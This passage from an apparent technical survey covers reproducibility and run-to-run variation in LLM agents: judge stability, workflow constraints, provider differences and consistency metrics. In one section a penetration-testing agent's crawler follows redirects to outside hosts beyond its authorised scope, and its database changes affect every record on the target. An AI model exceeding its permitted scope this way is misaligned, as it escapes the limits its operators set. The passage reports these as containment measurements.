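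This result is a problem for stable reports, because the part that removes false claims is itself a model. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) tested how much one model judge varied by sending it 100 requests and repeating them, unchanged, at least a day later. The judge gave the same full ranking both times in 78 cases.

In a related test with repeated batches of requests, the judge varied about as much within a day (median agreement 80.5%) as between days (80.0%). A verifier may well be steadier, because a ranking can differ in more ways than a verdict of true or false. Moutesidis does not report testing the verifier repeatedly on the same finding.

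### Why keeping 76 of 81 true findings was not enough

With both the verifier and the rules on, the system kept 76 of 81 true findings (93.8%). Moutesidis had required in advance 95% confidence that the rate was at least 90%. The lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so the result did not meet this requirement.

A system that kept exactly 90% of true findings would keep 76 or more out of 81 about 17% of the time, so the observed result is not strong evidence that the true rate is above 90%. Passing would have required keeping 78. The calculation also treats the 81 findings as independent, but they come from ten runs on two applications and many presumably concern the same flaws, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

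In one of the five losses, the verifier rejected a true finding because code had masked part of the recorded evidence to protect login details. The verifier needed an exact quote from the masked part to confirm that the agent had taken over an account, so two rules that were each sensible together made the finding impossible to prove.

### Correct rules that combine wrongly

Moutesidis describes six defects in which each rule worked as intended but the combination gave a wrong result. In one, the agent had proved that an outsider could take administrative control of the application, and it submitted exact quotes in the expected structured format. However, the program that graded the evidence read a field that could hold only plain text and was practically empty. It graded the evidence as thin, and the governor correctly lowered the severity because its policy did not allow a critical finding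 on thin evidence.

This kind of defect can make a trivial difference between runs important. If one run submits its proof as plain text and another the same proof in the structured format, the same flaw can receive two different severities. The fix was to convert all evidence to one format when the system saves it.

The second defect kept the agent from correcting the severity after it came out too low. The agent submitted the finding again with the missing proof attached, but the code that removes duplicates compared the type, address and title, found a match and kept the old record. The new proof never reached the program that sets the severity, and the log recorded only that the system had skipped a duplicate. The code now accepts a repeated claim if it comes with new evidence.

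Testing each rule separately would not have revealed either defect, because every rule followed its specification. A better test sends a known finding through the whole system and compares the final record with the expected one. Submitting the finding in every accepted format would expose the first defect, and resubmitting it with stronger proof would expose the second.

### What the canary could detect

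To test whether the agent stayed in scope, Moutesidis placed a decoy, called a canary, on the network. The agent had no permission to contact the canary, which recorded any contact. It recorded none in the 20-run study or the 40-run study. Zero contacts in 60 runs is strong evidence against frequent violations, but is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% per run. The pilot reported zero contacts in 15 runs, but the canary was not working in one of them, so the correct figure was zero in 14.

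A canary detects only contact with itself, and the system did contact other places outside the target. Its crawler, a tool that follows links automatically, visited a public code-hosting page in most runs of the 20-run study and in 11 of the 20 Juice Shop runs of the larger study. Each run of the 20-run study also looked up one outside internet address. Moutesidis reports these contacts alongside the canary result and doesn't claim that containment was complete.

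The crawler reached the outside page by following a redirect, an instruction from one web page to load another. A scope check on the first address doesn't cover the second unless the tool repeats the check before following the redirect. Blocking all network traffic to unlisted addresses would prevent this for every tool. Neither measure would have prevented the two database changes that affected every record, because those happened on the authorised target. The canary could not detect them there either.

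### How far the results extend

All the experiments used deliberately flawed training applications, and accuracy differed only on Juice Shop. The agent and the judges came from the same model family, and the judge in the 20-run study was a fresh session whose exact version nobody recorded. One person built the system, ran the experiments and analysed them, and no other team has replicated the work. The prompt also included a sentence indicating whether the verifier stage was on, which could have changed what the agent proposed.

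Moutesidis planned to have people judge the findings without knowing which group they came from, but this had not happened when the paper appeared in September 2026, and no results had followed by early October. The accuracy figures and the count of 76 out of 81 therefore depend on a model's judgment of what was true. Software directly recorded the number of findings that each layer marked false and the number of canary contacts, so those counts do not depend on that judgment.

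### Repeated runs in medicine and law

Genuine evidence can also differ between runs in other domains. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two online services, on 70 requests about blood glucose meters. Each of the 14 model-service combinations received every request five times a day for two days. The models had to give a label, a reason and exact quotes. Twelve combinations changed at least one label over the two days.

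Within a single day, the quoted passages changed on more requests than the labels did in 12 of the 14 combinations. With Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service, the label changed on 11 of the 70 requests and the passage on 23. A reviewer who compares only the labels would miss many changes in the passages, so asking for evidence may reveal more variation than asking for a label alone.

Suzuki also ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on a single graphics processor with batch-invariant software. All 700 outputs exactly matched the first answer to the same request. In a further test with eight requests at a time, switching off batch invariance made the output vary on 58 of the 70 requests and the label vary on 5. The stability here came from how the model was run, not from a check on its quotes. The study measured single model calls, not agent runs, and did not assess which answers were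 correct. Suzuki works for the company GFLOPS and built the deterministic system that the commercial models compare badly with.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their whole clinical test three times. With Claude Opus 5, the share of claims with a genuine quote was 98.0%, 99.1% and 98.5%, while the share with full support was 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. The full-support share varied more than the genuine-quote share for 12 of the 14 models, partly because a figure near 100% can't vary much. The model judge may also have added some variation. These figures are averages over hundreds of claims, so they don't show how often an individual answer changed.

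Code can also remove citations that fail a check instead of rejecting the whole output. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal questions from Italian tax-court judgments, together with the laws and cases behind each decision. A program then deleted every reference it couldn't find in the judgment. To see how much the model varied, they processed 50 judgments twice at temperature zero with the same seed. The first run extracted 78 legal questions and the second extracted 83, with 63 matching between the runs.

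The F1 score, a common measure of agreement, is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in both runs. For the questions, it was 2 × 63 / (78 + 83), or 78.3%. For the references within the 63 shared questions, it was 73.2%, and for seven of those questions the runs shared no references. Two human experts who annotated judgments independently agreed more closely, at 88.1% for the questions and 97.1% for the references.

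The comparison between runs used the output before the program deleted anything. Deleting invented references would probably bring the two runs closer together, because they are unlikely to invent the same ones. But if the runs cite different statutes that both appear in the judgment, the program would still keep both.

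## Fixed workflows and schemas

The checks described so far apply to what an agent has already proposed. A designer can also give the agent a fixed workflow, so that its runs have fewer chances to diverge. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 agents in real use in detail and found that 16 followed a workflow that people had defined in advance. One always looks up insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks, but the model decides how to do each step.

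### How the constraints work

Suppose the accounts department replaces the invoice agent's open loop with four states: open the invoice, open the purchase order, compare them, and write a recommendation. The agent is always in exactly one state, and code permits only certain moves between states. This is finite-state execution. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, an August 2026 study by the independent researcher Saransh Dhage, combines it with four other constraints:

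- Each state permits one tool, and the model has to call it.
- Code checks that the tool's output has the expected form before the agent moves on.
- If the output fails this check, the software repeats the state up to a fixed number of times and then halts the run.
- Before calling any tool, the model must submit a plan that lists each state and the tool it intends to use there. Code compares the plan with the permitted sequence and asks for a new one, by default at most twice, if they don't match.

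With Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't let developers require a particular tool, the first constraint could not guarantee the call.

When a workflow fixes which tools an agent calls, the model still chooses their arguments, such as which file to open or which records to select. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found an average similarity between runs of about 0.87 for the order of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments. Permitting only one tool in each state therefore constrains the order of tools, which already varied less than the arguments.

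### Two tasks, two models

Dhage tested the constraints on two invented tasks. In one, the agent calculates expected credit losses for 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. In the other, it classifies ten contract clauses by keyword, using a fixed order of priority. Both tasks have four steps in a set order, and fixed rules determine the right answers, so an ordinary program could do either without a model. The tests used Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, two older open models, at a fixed low temperature.

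The main measure is the share of runs whose complete recorded trajectory, including the plan, exactly matches the most common one. Each figure in the table comes from 100 runs.

| Task | Model | No constraints | All except the plan schema | All, including the plan schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit losses | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Credit losses | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
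| Contract clauses | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

Without the plan schema, the constraints raised reproducibility in one of the four cases, lowered it in two and had no detectable effect in the other. The study's p-values are 0.006 for the rise, and 0.038 (Qwen) and below 0.001 (Gemma) for the falls. A standard comparison of two proportions on the same counts gives higher p-values, about 0.07 for the rise, and 0.08 (Qwen) and 0.01 (Gemma) for the falls, so only Gemma's fall on the contract task looks reasonably secure. The agents completed 97% to 100% of runs correctly both with and without these constraints.

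### Tracing the variation to the plan

To find out why a stricter procedure could make runs less repeatable, Dhage measured agreement between runs separately for the plan, the tool sequence, the state sequence and the final output. Successful runs agreed almost perfectly on the last three, even without constraints. Agreement on the plan was much lower, at 0.33 to 0.55 in the worst cases for Gemma.

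At this stage the model wrote its plan as free text, so one run might call the first step "load_document" and another "Load Document". The software ran the same tool in the same state in both cases, but the exact-match measure counted the runs as different trajectories.

The study also reports an index that averages agreement across the four layers. If agreement is 0.4 for the plans and perfect for the other three layers, the index is 0.85. A reader could not tell from the index alone whether the runs differed in wording or in results.

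Dhage attributes the rises and falls to chance, because a different phrasing could dominate each batch of 100 runs. But a p-value below 0.001 would make chance an unlikely explanation. The constraints may instead have changed how the models phrased their plans, perhaps through differences in the prompt. Either way, the falls would not mean that the agents did the work less consistently.

### What the plan schema improved

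Adding the plan schema brought exact-match reproducibility to 1.000 in three cases and 0.980 in the fourth, Qwen on the credit-loss task. In two of the 100 runs for that case, the model still hadn't called the required tool after all its retries. These figures are from the results section, whereas the abstract gives 1.000 for all four cases. Even 100 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 3%.

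Part of the improvement comes from how the system logs plans. When a plan passes the check, the system logs a standard list of states and tools instead of the model's own text. Each state permits only one tool and the states have only one order, so every run that passes logs the same list. Plan-level agreement among these runs is therefore perfect by construction.

Rescoring the earlier runs with the plan text removed or converted to the standard list would have measured this effect, but the study reports no such comparison. They would probably also have scored close to 1 under that rescoring, since the other layers already agreed almost perfectly. If so, most of the rise from 0.38 to 1.000 for Gemma on the contract task comes from a change in what the measure counts, and the agent was probably doing the same thing all along.

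The other constraints in this experiment already prevented the model from skipping a step. A plan check could still be useful in a system that lets the model choose its tools, because it can reject a plan that lacks a necessary step before any tool runs. A standard format would also help if people had to approve each plan, since they could compare plans without interpreting the wording.

Similar caution applies to *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026), an earlier design for scientific work from which the study takes its method of logging failed actions. R-LAM records every action with its output and can replay a run by reading the stored outputs back in order. The replay matches the original because it doesn't run the actions again. This helps an auditor trace a result, but it doesn't show whether a new run would produce the same one.

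### Token and latency costs

The next table compares runs with all the constraints, all except the plan schema, and none. Latency is the median time per run.

| Task | Model | Tokens, against none | Tokens, against the others | Latency, against none | Latency, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit losses | Qwen | −14.8% | +2.4% | −14.2% | −12.1% |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | −16.7% | +3.1% | −24.7% | −21.2% |
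| Credit losses | Gemma | −15.9% | +4.7% | +47.0% | +23.6% |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | −16.5% | +3.8% | +41.4% | +14.7% |

The constraints reduced token use with both models, and the plan schema added back only a little. Qwen also became faster, while Gemma became much slower. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to produce a valid plan, but did not count the attempts. Extra attempts should also use extra tokens, but the plan schema added only slightly more tokens for Gemma than for Qwen.

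The company hosting Gemma may have been slower during the runs with the plan schema, which came after the others. When the study extended these runs from 50 to 100, Gemma's slowdown on the credit-loss task rose from 14.4% to 23.6%. The study treats this increase as a sign that the effect is robust, but a busier server during the second batch could equally explain it.

### The same model from different providers

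Both models ran through OpenRouter, which sends each request to one of several providers that host the model. By default, OpenRouter picks a provider at random, favoring those with a good combination of price, speed and reliability, according to its undated documentation page *Provider Routing*. Later requests in a conversation may stay with the same provider for a while, but another can take over if a request fails. Two runs of an unchanged agent can therefore use different providers, and a measured difference between two versions of an agent may be partly due to the providers.

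In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tests to several providers of six open models. With Gemma-3-27B, accuracy on maths problems ranged from 53% to 72% across four providers, and the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven providers. The tests were short, so chance accounts for some of the spread. More expensive providers were usually faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy.

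One possible cause is the number format. *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit of 104 hosted versions of 14 open models, lists declared formats from 16 bits down to 4, and some providers state none. He and colleagues found that two services with the same label can differ sharply in accuracy, so matching the declared format isn't enough. Services can also handle errors differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong status codes and empty error messages among the ways a service can fail. An agent's software might retry after one kind of error and stop after another.

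Dhage noticed the problem when an outage at a provider produced malformed responses. The study then used a single provider for each model, and discarded and repeated requests that failed because of provider faults. OpenRouter lets a developer restrict requests to one provider by naming it and switching off fallbacks.

Always using the same provider doesn't prevent its service from changing. He et al. repeated their tests 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest provider that met their standards for accuracy and availability changed in 4 of 17 comparisons over the first interval and 2 of 18 over the second. The causes included new rate limits, providers leaving the market and occasional drops in quality.

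### Validating a workflow before it runs

A single permitted sequence is too restrictive for scientists who want to try different analyses. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes schema-gated orchestration as an alternative. A researcher discusses the work with a model in ordinary language, and the model can suggest anything, but the software runs only workflows from a registry, and only after the complete request passes a check against a schema.

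Many systems already check individual tool calls. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) describes tools that reject calls with the wrong fields and run the same procedure for all others, whichever model made them. But calls that are each valid may not work together. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a workflow that loads a dataset, trains a predictive model on some of its columns, and uses that model to design a material. Each call can have the right fields even though the dataset lacks the chosen columns. A check on the whole workflow compares each step's output with the input the next step requires, and finds the mismatch before anything runs.

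The language model still helps choose the workflow and its settings. If a researcher doesn't specify a method for testing the predictive model, the language model might fill in different valid methods in two runs. In the proposed design, a missing required setting leads to a question for the researcher. This prevents the variation as long as the schema marks the testing method as required and the language model doesn't fill it in before the researcher is asked.

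*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) narrows the model's role further, to translating a question into a structured request, for example by turning "European population" into the dataset code EUR. Code then builds the workflow from that request. Identical requests always produce identical workflows, so only the translation can vary at this stage.

Schema-gated orchestration has not yet been tested in real use. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 industrial researchers, who wanted both repeatable execution and the freedom to change an analysis quickly. They then had language models from three families score 20 existing systems on these two qualities. Only two systems scored at least 3.5 out of 5 on both. The models largely agreed with one another, but their scores may still be wrong. Most of the team works for Intellegens, a software company, and the interviewees came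 from its customers.

The design's main limitation is that it cannot run an analysis that isn't in the registry. Someone has to write, test and maintain an entry for each tool and workflow. That work is worthwhile for an established procedure with many users, but new research may need analyses that nobody has added yet.

### Code that a model writes in advance

A more drastic option is to use the model only while building the system. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a model writes a program once. Other software checks the program's security and syntax, runs it on test cases and compares its output with known answers. The program then decides what happens in every case, without a model. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a similar design whose main aim is to keep the data itself away from the model.

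On 400 function-calling tasks, the compiled programs gave the same output every time because they made no model calls, while direct calls to Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero were 95% reproducible. In 16 of the 400 tasks (4%), the accuracy check rejected the program before it went into use. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, compared with 552 for each direct call, so a program uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses.

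Compiling moves the variation to when the model writes the program. If the model wrote it again, the new version might treat some cases differently, and switching to it would change all those cases at once. An error that the tests miss recurs in every case it affects, whereas a model called separately for each case might make it only occasionally.

Trooskens and colleagues, several of whom work at XY.AI Labs, also tested the approach on 5,680 invoices that were poorly scanned and had many different layouts. A program that relied only on fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, and 9.2% of currency amounts. When the program could call a model to read the fields, with a fixed prompt and output format, it extracted 80.0% of the key fields correctly, the same as with direct calls to the model.

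Those model calls can still vary, so a fixed rule can give different decisions, as with the p-values in VERITAS. In one of the team's examples, a model reads a patient's notes and a rule decides whether an insurer pays for a drug. Patients without diabetes need a body mass index of at least 30 and a record of failed earlier treatment. Suppose the notes contain two measurements, 29.6 and 30.2. The rule refuses the drug if the model extracts the first and approves it if the model extracts the second. The example's schema accepts any value between 10 and 100, so either measurement would pass.

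### Tasks that don't fit a fixed sequence

A fixed sequence suits a task only if its designer can list every path in advance, as *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) argues for engineering work. Dhage did not test tasks with branches and warns against assuming that the results extend to them.

The four-state version of the invoice agent has no step for reading the buyer's email. Its runs would agree more closely on which documents to open, but they would all miss the email. If the buyer had approved the extra hours in that email, the agent could wrongly query the invoice every time. An agent free to choose which documents to open would find the approval in at least some runs, though its trajectories would match less often.

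The designer could add a state for emails, but the next invoice might refer to a timesheet or a change to the contract. Each possibility needs another branch and a rule for when to take it. Code can apply the rule if the invoice contains something unmistakable, such as a contract number. If a model has to judge whether "as agreed" refers to a document worth finding, runs can diverge at that branch. The model still has to choose between pay and query in the last state, and fixing the order of steps doesn't make a close choice clearer.

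Trooskens and colleagues recommend full compilation only where every step has a definite answer. Where the order of steps is known but some steps need interpretation, they recommend a compiled program with limited model calls. They reserve agents for tasks where the system has to discover the steps as it goes.

*StateM* (2026) offers a compromise for long tasks, in which the agent works freely within a state but must meet set conditions before moving to the next. The invoice agent, for instance, could read whatever it liked but could not start its recommendation until it had recorded a search for written approval. Every run would include a search, though different runs might search different places. StateM also lets the agent edit the workflow. Mandl and colleagues' design would forbid any edit that loosened the conditions for accepting the agent's own work.

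*Auto* (2026) describes another compromise, in which a compiled program handles familiar inputs and the original agent handles unfamiliar ones. The software records what the agent does and includes it in the next version of the program. The program would handle routine invoices the same way each time, but unusual ones, where the right recommendation is least obvious, would still go to an agent whose answer can change between runs.

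## Measures of variation between runs

Two runs of an agent can agree in one respect and differ in another, so a measure of variation depends on what it compares. From finest to coarsest, it can compare the final text, the arguments of each tool call, the order of the tool calls, the end state (what a run leaves behind in files and databases), the decision, or only whether the run succeeded. Runs that agree on all of these can still differ in cost.

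### Five invoices, five runs each

Suppose the invoice agent handles each of five invoices five times. In every run it opens the invoice (I) and the purchase order (O), in some runs it also opens the email thread (E), and it ends each run with a recommendation. The letters show the order the agent opened the documents in.

| Invoice | Right answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
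| 1 | pay | IO pay | IO pay | IO pay | IO pay | IO pay |
| 2 | pay | IOE pay | IEO pay | IOE pay | IEO pay | IOE pay |
| 3 | query | IOE pay | IOE query | IOE pay | IOE query | IOE pay |
| 4 | reject | IO pay | IO pay | IO pay | IO pay | IO pay |
| 5 | query | IO pay | IO reject | IO reject | IO pay | IO pay |

The exact-match rate is the share of pairs of runs with identical results. The five runs for invoice 2 form ten pairs. The three IOE runs form three matching pairs and the two IEO runs form one, so the rate is 4/10. Dhage's study of fixed workflows instead used the share of runs that match the most common result, which would be 3/5 here. With n runs, that share is always at least 1/n, but the pairwise rate can be 0, so the two rates are not comparable.

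Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs whose decisions differ. If n(1) runs reach the first decision, n(2) the second, and so on, it is

D = 1 − [n(1)(n(1) − 1) + n(2)(n(2) − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

D ranges from 0 to 1. For invoice 3, it is 1 − (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4) = 0.6. If an agent is equally likely to recommend pay or query, half of all pairs of runs will disagree in the long run, but five runs can only give an estimate of 0, 0.4 or 0.6.

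Tool-sequence similarity uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

Turning IOE into IEO takes two replacements, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Averaging over all pairs gives a score between 0 and 1 for each task.

| Measure | Invoice 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
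|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of tool order and recommendation | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Tool-sequence similarity | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement on the recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Disagreement on success | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The tool order varies most on invoice 2, although the recommendation never changes. The recommendation varies on invoices 3 and 5, where the tool order is always the same. Success varies only on invoice 3, because the agent's two recommendations for invoice 5, pay and reject, are both wrong. Invoice 4 gets a perfect score on every measure even though the agent is wrong about it in every run.

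### Success at least once and success every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. To decide whether a run succeeded, it compares the database at the end of the run with the one correct end state. In one task, the agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of a water bottle and its messages contain two particular amounts. The rest of the conversation can vary, so an agent that issued the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

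The same team introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds. If c of n runs succeed, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it is zero if k is larger than n. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. When k equals n, pass@k is whether any run succeeded and pass^k is whether every run did, which is how *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) defines them.

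For the five invoices, the results are:

| | Invoice 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| pass@2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| pass^2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that substituting a measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. For invoice 3, where the measured rate is 0.4, this formula gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The matching estimate of pass^2, 0.4² = 0.16, is too high on average.

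Calculating pass^k from an average success rate over many tasks is also unreliable. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, and pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%. The measured figure was higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks far more reliably than others, as the coding agents did on SWE-bench Verified.

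*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness as pass^3 divided by pass@1. In the invoice example, this ratio is 0.40/0.48 = 0.83. Invoices 4 and 5 add nothing to either number, so the ratio describes how reliably the agent repeats its successes. An agent that always solves one task in ten and always fails the rest would score the maximum of 1.

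### Tool order and arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the independent researcher Abel Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending a message. Each of the 1,140 runs produced a trace, a record of the tool calls and the final response. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models.

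Besides tool-sequence similarity, Yagubyan measured argument consistency, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each step that two runs both reach, Yagubyan divided the number of argument-value pairs that the two calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. The score is the average over all these steps and all pairs of runs. Suppose the invoice agent searches emails for "Hart Ltd" since "1 March" in one run and for "Hart Ltd" since "2026-03-01" in another. The calls share one of three distinct argument-value pairs, so they score 0.33, even though both search for the same emails.

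Fewer than 5% of final texts matched exactly, even among runs with identical tool sequences. Argument consistency was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on the others.

The gap between the overall averages, 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments, is partly a product of the formulas, which put the two measures on different scales. If two runs each make three calls and one tool differs, their tool-sequence similarity is 0.67. If two calls each have three arguments and one value differs, their argument consistency is 0.5, because both versions of the value count towards the total. Calls to different tools at the same step usually score zero for arguments, so a difference in tool order lowers both measures. It is still plausible that arguments vary more than tool order.

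When tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency had no detectable relationship with correctness (correlation 0.12, p = 0.31). Yagubyan concludes that developers can use agreement on tools as a sign of reliability even when they don't know the right answers.

The scoring rules probably account for some of this. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so skipping one both lowered the similarity score and made the run fail. The rules for arguments were more lenient and accepted, for instance, a name with or without capitals, so many differences in arguments could not affect whether a run counted as correct. Such differences can matter a great deal in other tasks, as with the two database queries that select different customers. Each similarity score also describes a group of ten runs,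 so the result doesn't show that a single run with an unusual tool order is more likely to be wrong.

The study used a temperature of 1.0 for all runs and did not compare other settings. The models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may well score differently, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with them.

### Outcome, trajectory and resource consistency

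*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader set of measures covering four aspects of reliability, including consistency between runs under the same conditions.

Outcome consistency concerns success. If p(t) is the share of runs that succeed on task t, the score is the average over tasks of

[2p(t) − 1]²

This score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance on every task. Both have the same accuracy, but the first scores 1 and the second would score 0.04 over many runs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the first is far easier to manage, because people can learn which tasks not to give it. In the invoice example, invoice 3 scores 0.04 and the others score 1, so the average is 0.81.

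With few runs, the score is too high on average. A task with a true 50% chance of success should score 0, but five runs give 0.2 on average, since chance usually makes the split between successes and failures more uneven than the true odds. An early preprint had a mistake in this calculation, so the later conference version is the better source for the formula.

Trajectory consistency has two parts. One is the tool-sequence similarity defined above, applied to all of an agent's actions. The other ignores order and compares the proportions of each type of action. It subtracts from 1 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs with no action type in common:

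JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

P and Q are the proportions in the two runs, M is their average, and H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, which measures how evenly the proportions are spread. IOE and IEO have the same proportions, so invoice 2 scores 1 on this part, but it scores 0.6 on the sequence part.

Resource consistency covers costs such as money, time and the number of calls. For each resource, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, and the score is

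exp(−average CV)

Four runs that use 1,000 tokens each and one that uses 6,000 have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000. Their CV is 1, so the score for tokens is 0.37. The score is 1 when every run uses the same number of tokens and approaches 0 as the CV grows.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each model five times on every task. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because a separate audit had found errors in them.

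Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall reliability score that includes consistency rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and showed almost no improvement on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low to modest even for the newest models. Token and compute use varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

Agents were also more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them, a pattern the team calls "what but not when". Here too, the formulas contribute to the gap. If one run opens with IO and another with IOE, the extra step reduces the sequence score to 0.67 but the proportion score only to 0.81, even though the shared steps are in the same order.

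Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Repeated failure may also explain some of the smaller models' consistency, because a task that a model always fails gets the same outcome consistency score as one it always solves. The team gives this explanation for models that became more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions.

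These experiments used a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, so the scores may be higher than in ordinary use. However, the coding agents in the 60,000-trajectory experiment still varied between runs at zero temperature. Each set of tasks used only one scaffold, and another scaffold might produce a different pattern.

The team averages outcome, trajectory and resource consistency into one score, and advises users to examine the separate scores as well. The separate scores matter in the invoice example because a stable tool order on invoice 3 would raise the average, even though the supplier's payment would still depend on the run.

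### Differences between tasks and variation within a task

An agent's results can vary because some tasks are harder than others, or because the same task turns out differently when run again. The law of total variance separates these two sources, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data variance and prediction variance, respectively.

Score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p(t) be the chance of success on task t. The average of p(t) over all tasks is pass@1. For a randomly chosen run of a randomly chosen task, the total variance is

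pass@1 × (1 − pass@1)

Within one task, the variance is p(t) × [1 − p(t)], or p(t) − p(t)². The average of the first term is pass@1. The second term, p(t)², is the chance that two independent runs both succeed, so its average is pass^2. Therefore

variation within tasks = pass@1 − pass^2

Subtracting this from the total leaves

differences between tasks = pass^2 − (pass@1)²

For the five invoices, pass@1 is 0.48 and pass^2 is 0.42. The within-task variance is 0.48 − 0.42, or 0.06, and the between-task variance is 0.42 − 0.48², or about 0.19. Differences between runs of the same invoice account for roughly a quarter of the total variance in success, and all of those differences come from invoice 3.

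The within-task part is also half the average disagreement on success, which was 0.12, because two runs can disagree in two ways, with success first or failure first, and each has probability p(t) × [1 − p(t)]. Outcome consistency gives the same information, since [2p − 1]² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). A report that gives pass@1 and pass^2 therefore shows how much success varies between runs.

As Wang explains, a company that will only ever give an agent one fixed list of tasks needs the within-task part of the variation. If the tasks stand for a wider range of work, the differences between them also create uncertainty, because another sample of tasks could have been easier or harder. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a part for differences between wordings of the same prompt.

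*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the between-task variance divided by the total variance. It compares two evaluations with 73% accuracy, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with an ICC of 0.30. By the formulas above, two runs of the same task would disagree on success about 13% of the time in the first evaluation and 28% in the second.

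A higher ICC means steadier results when accuracy is equal on the same tasks, but it can mislead when accuracy differs. On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. They call this a dramatic improvement in consistency, but the same formulas imply that two runs disagreed about 9% of the time with GPT-4o and about 18% of the time with GPT-5. GPT-4o was wrong almost every time, which left little room for disagreement. GPT-5's ICC is higher because its successes were concentrated on particular questions.

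The ICC also depends on the choice of tasks. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of success on every task, the ICC is 0 because the chance of success doesn't vary between tasks, even though almost every run succeeds.

### An average that hides half the tasks

The software company Explyt tests its coding assistant on 16 programming scenarios. In each scenario, another model plays the user, once as a relaxed person and once as a rude one, which makes 32 test points. For *AgentLens* (2026), Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues ran all 32 five times with an unchanged assistant built on the open model GLM-5.1. They chose a mid-range model because it would be unstable enough to show variation.

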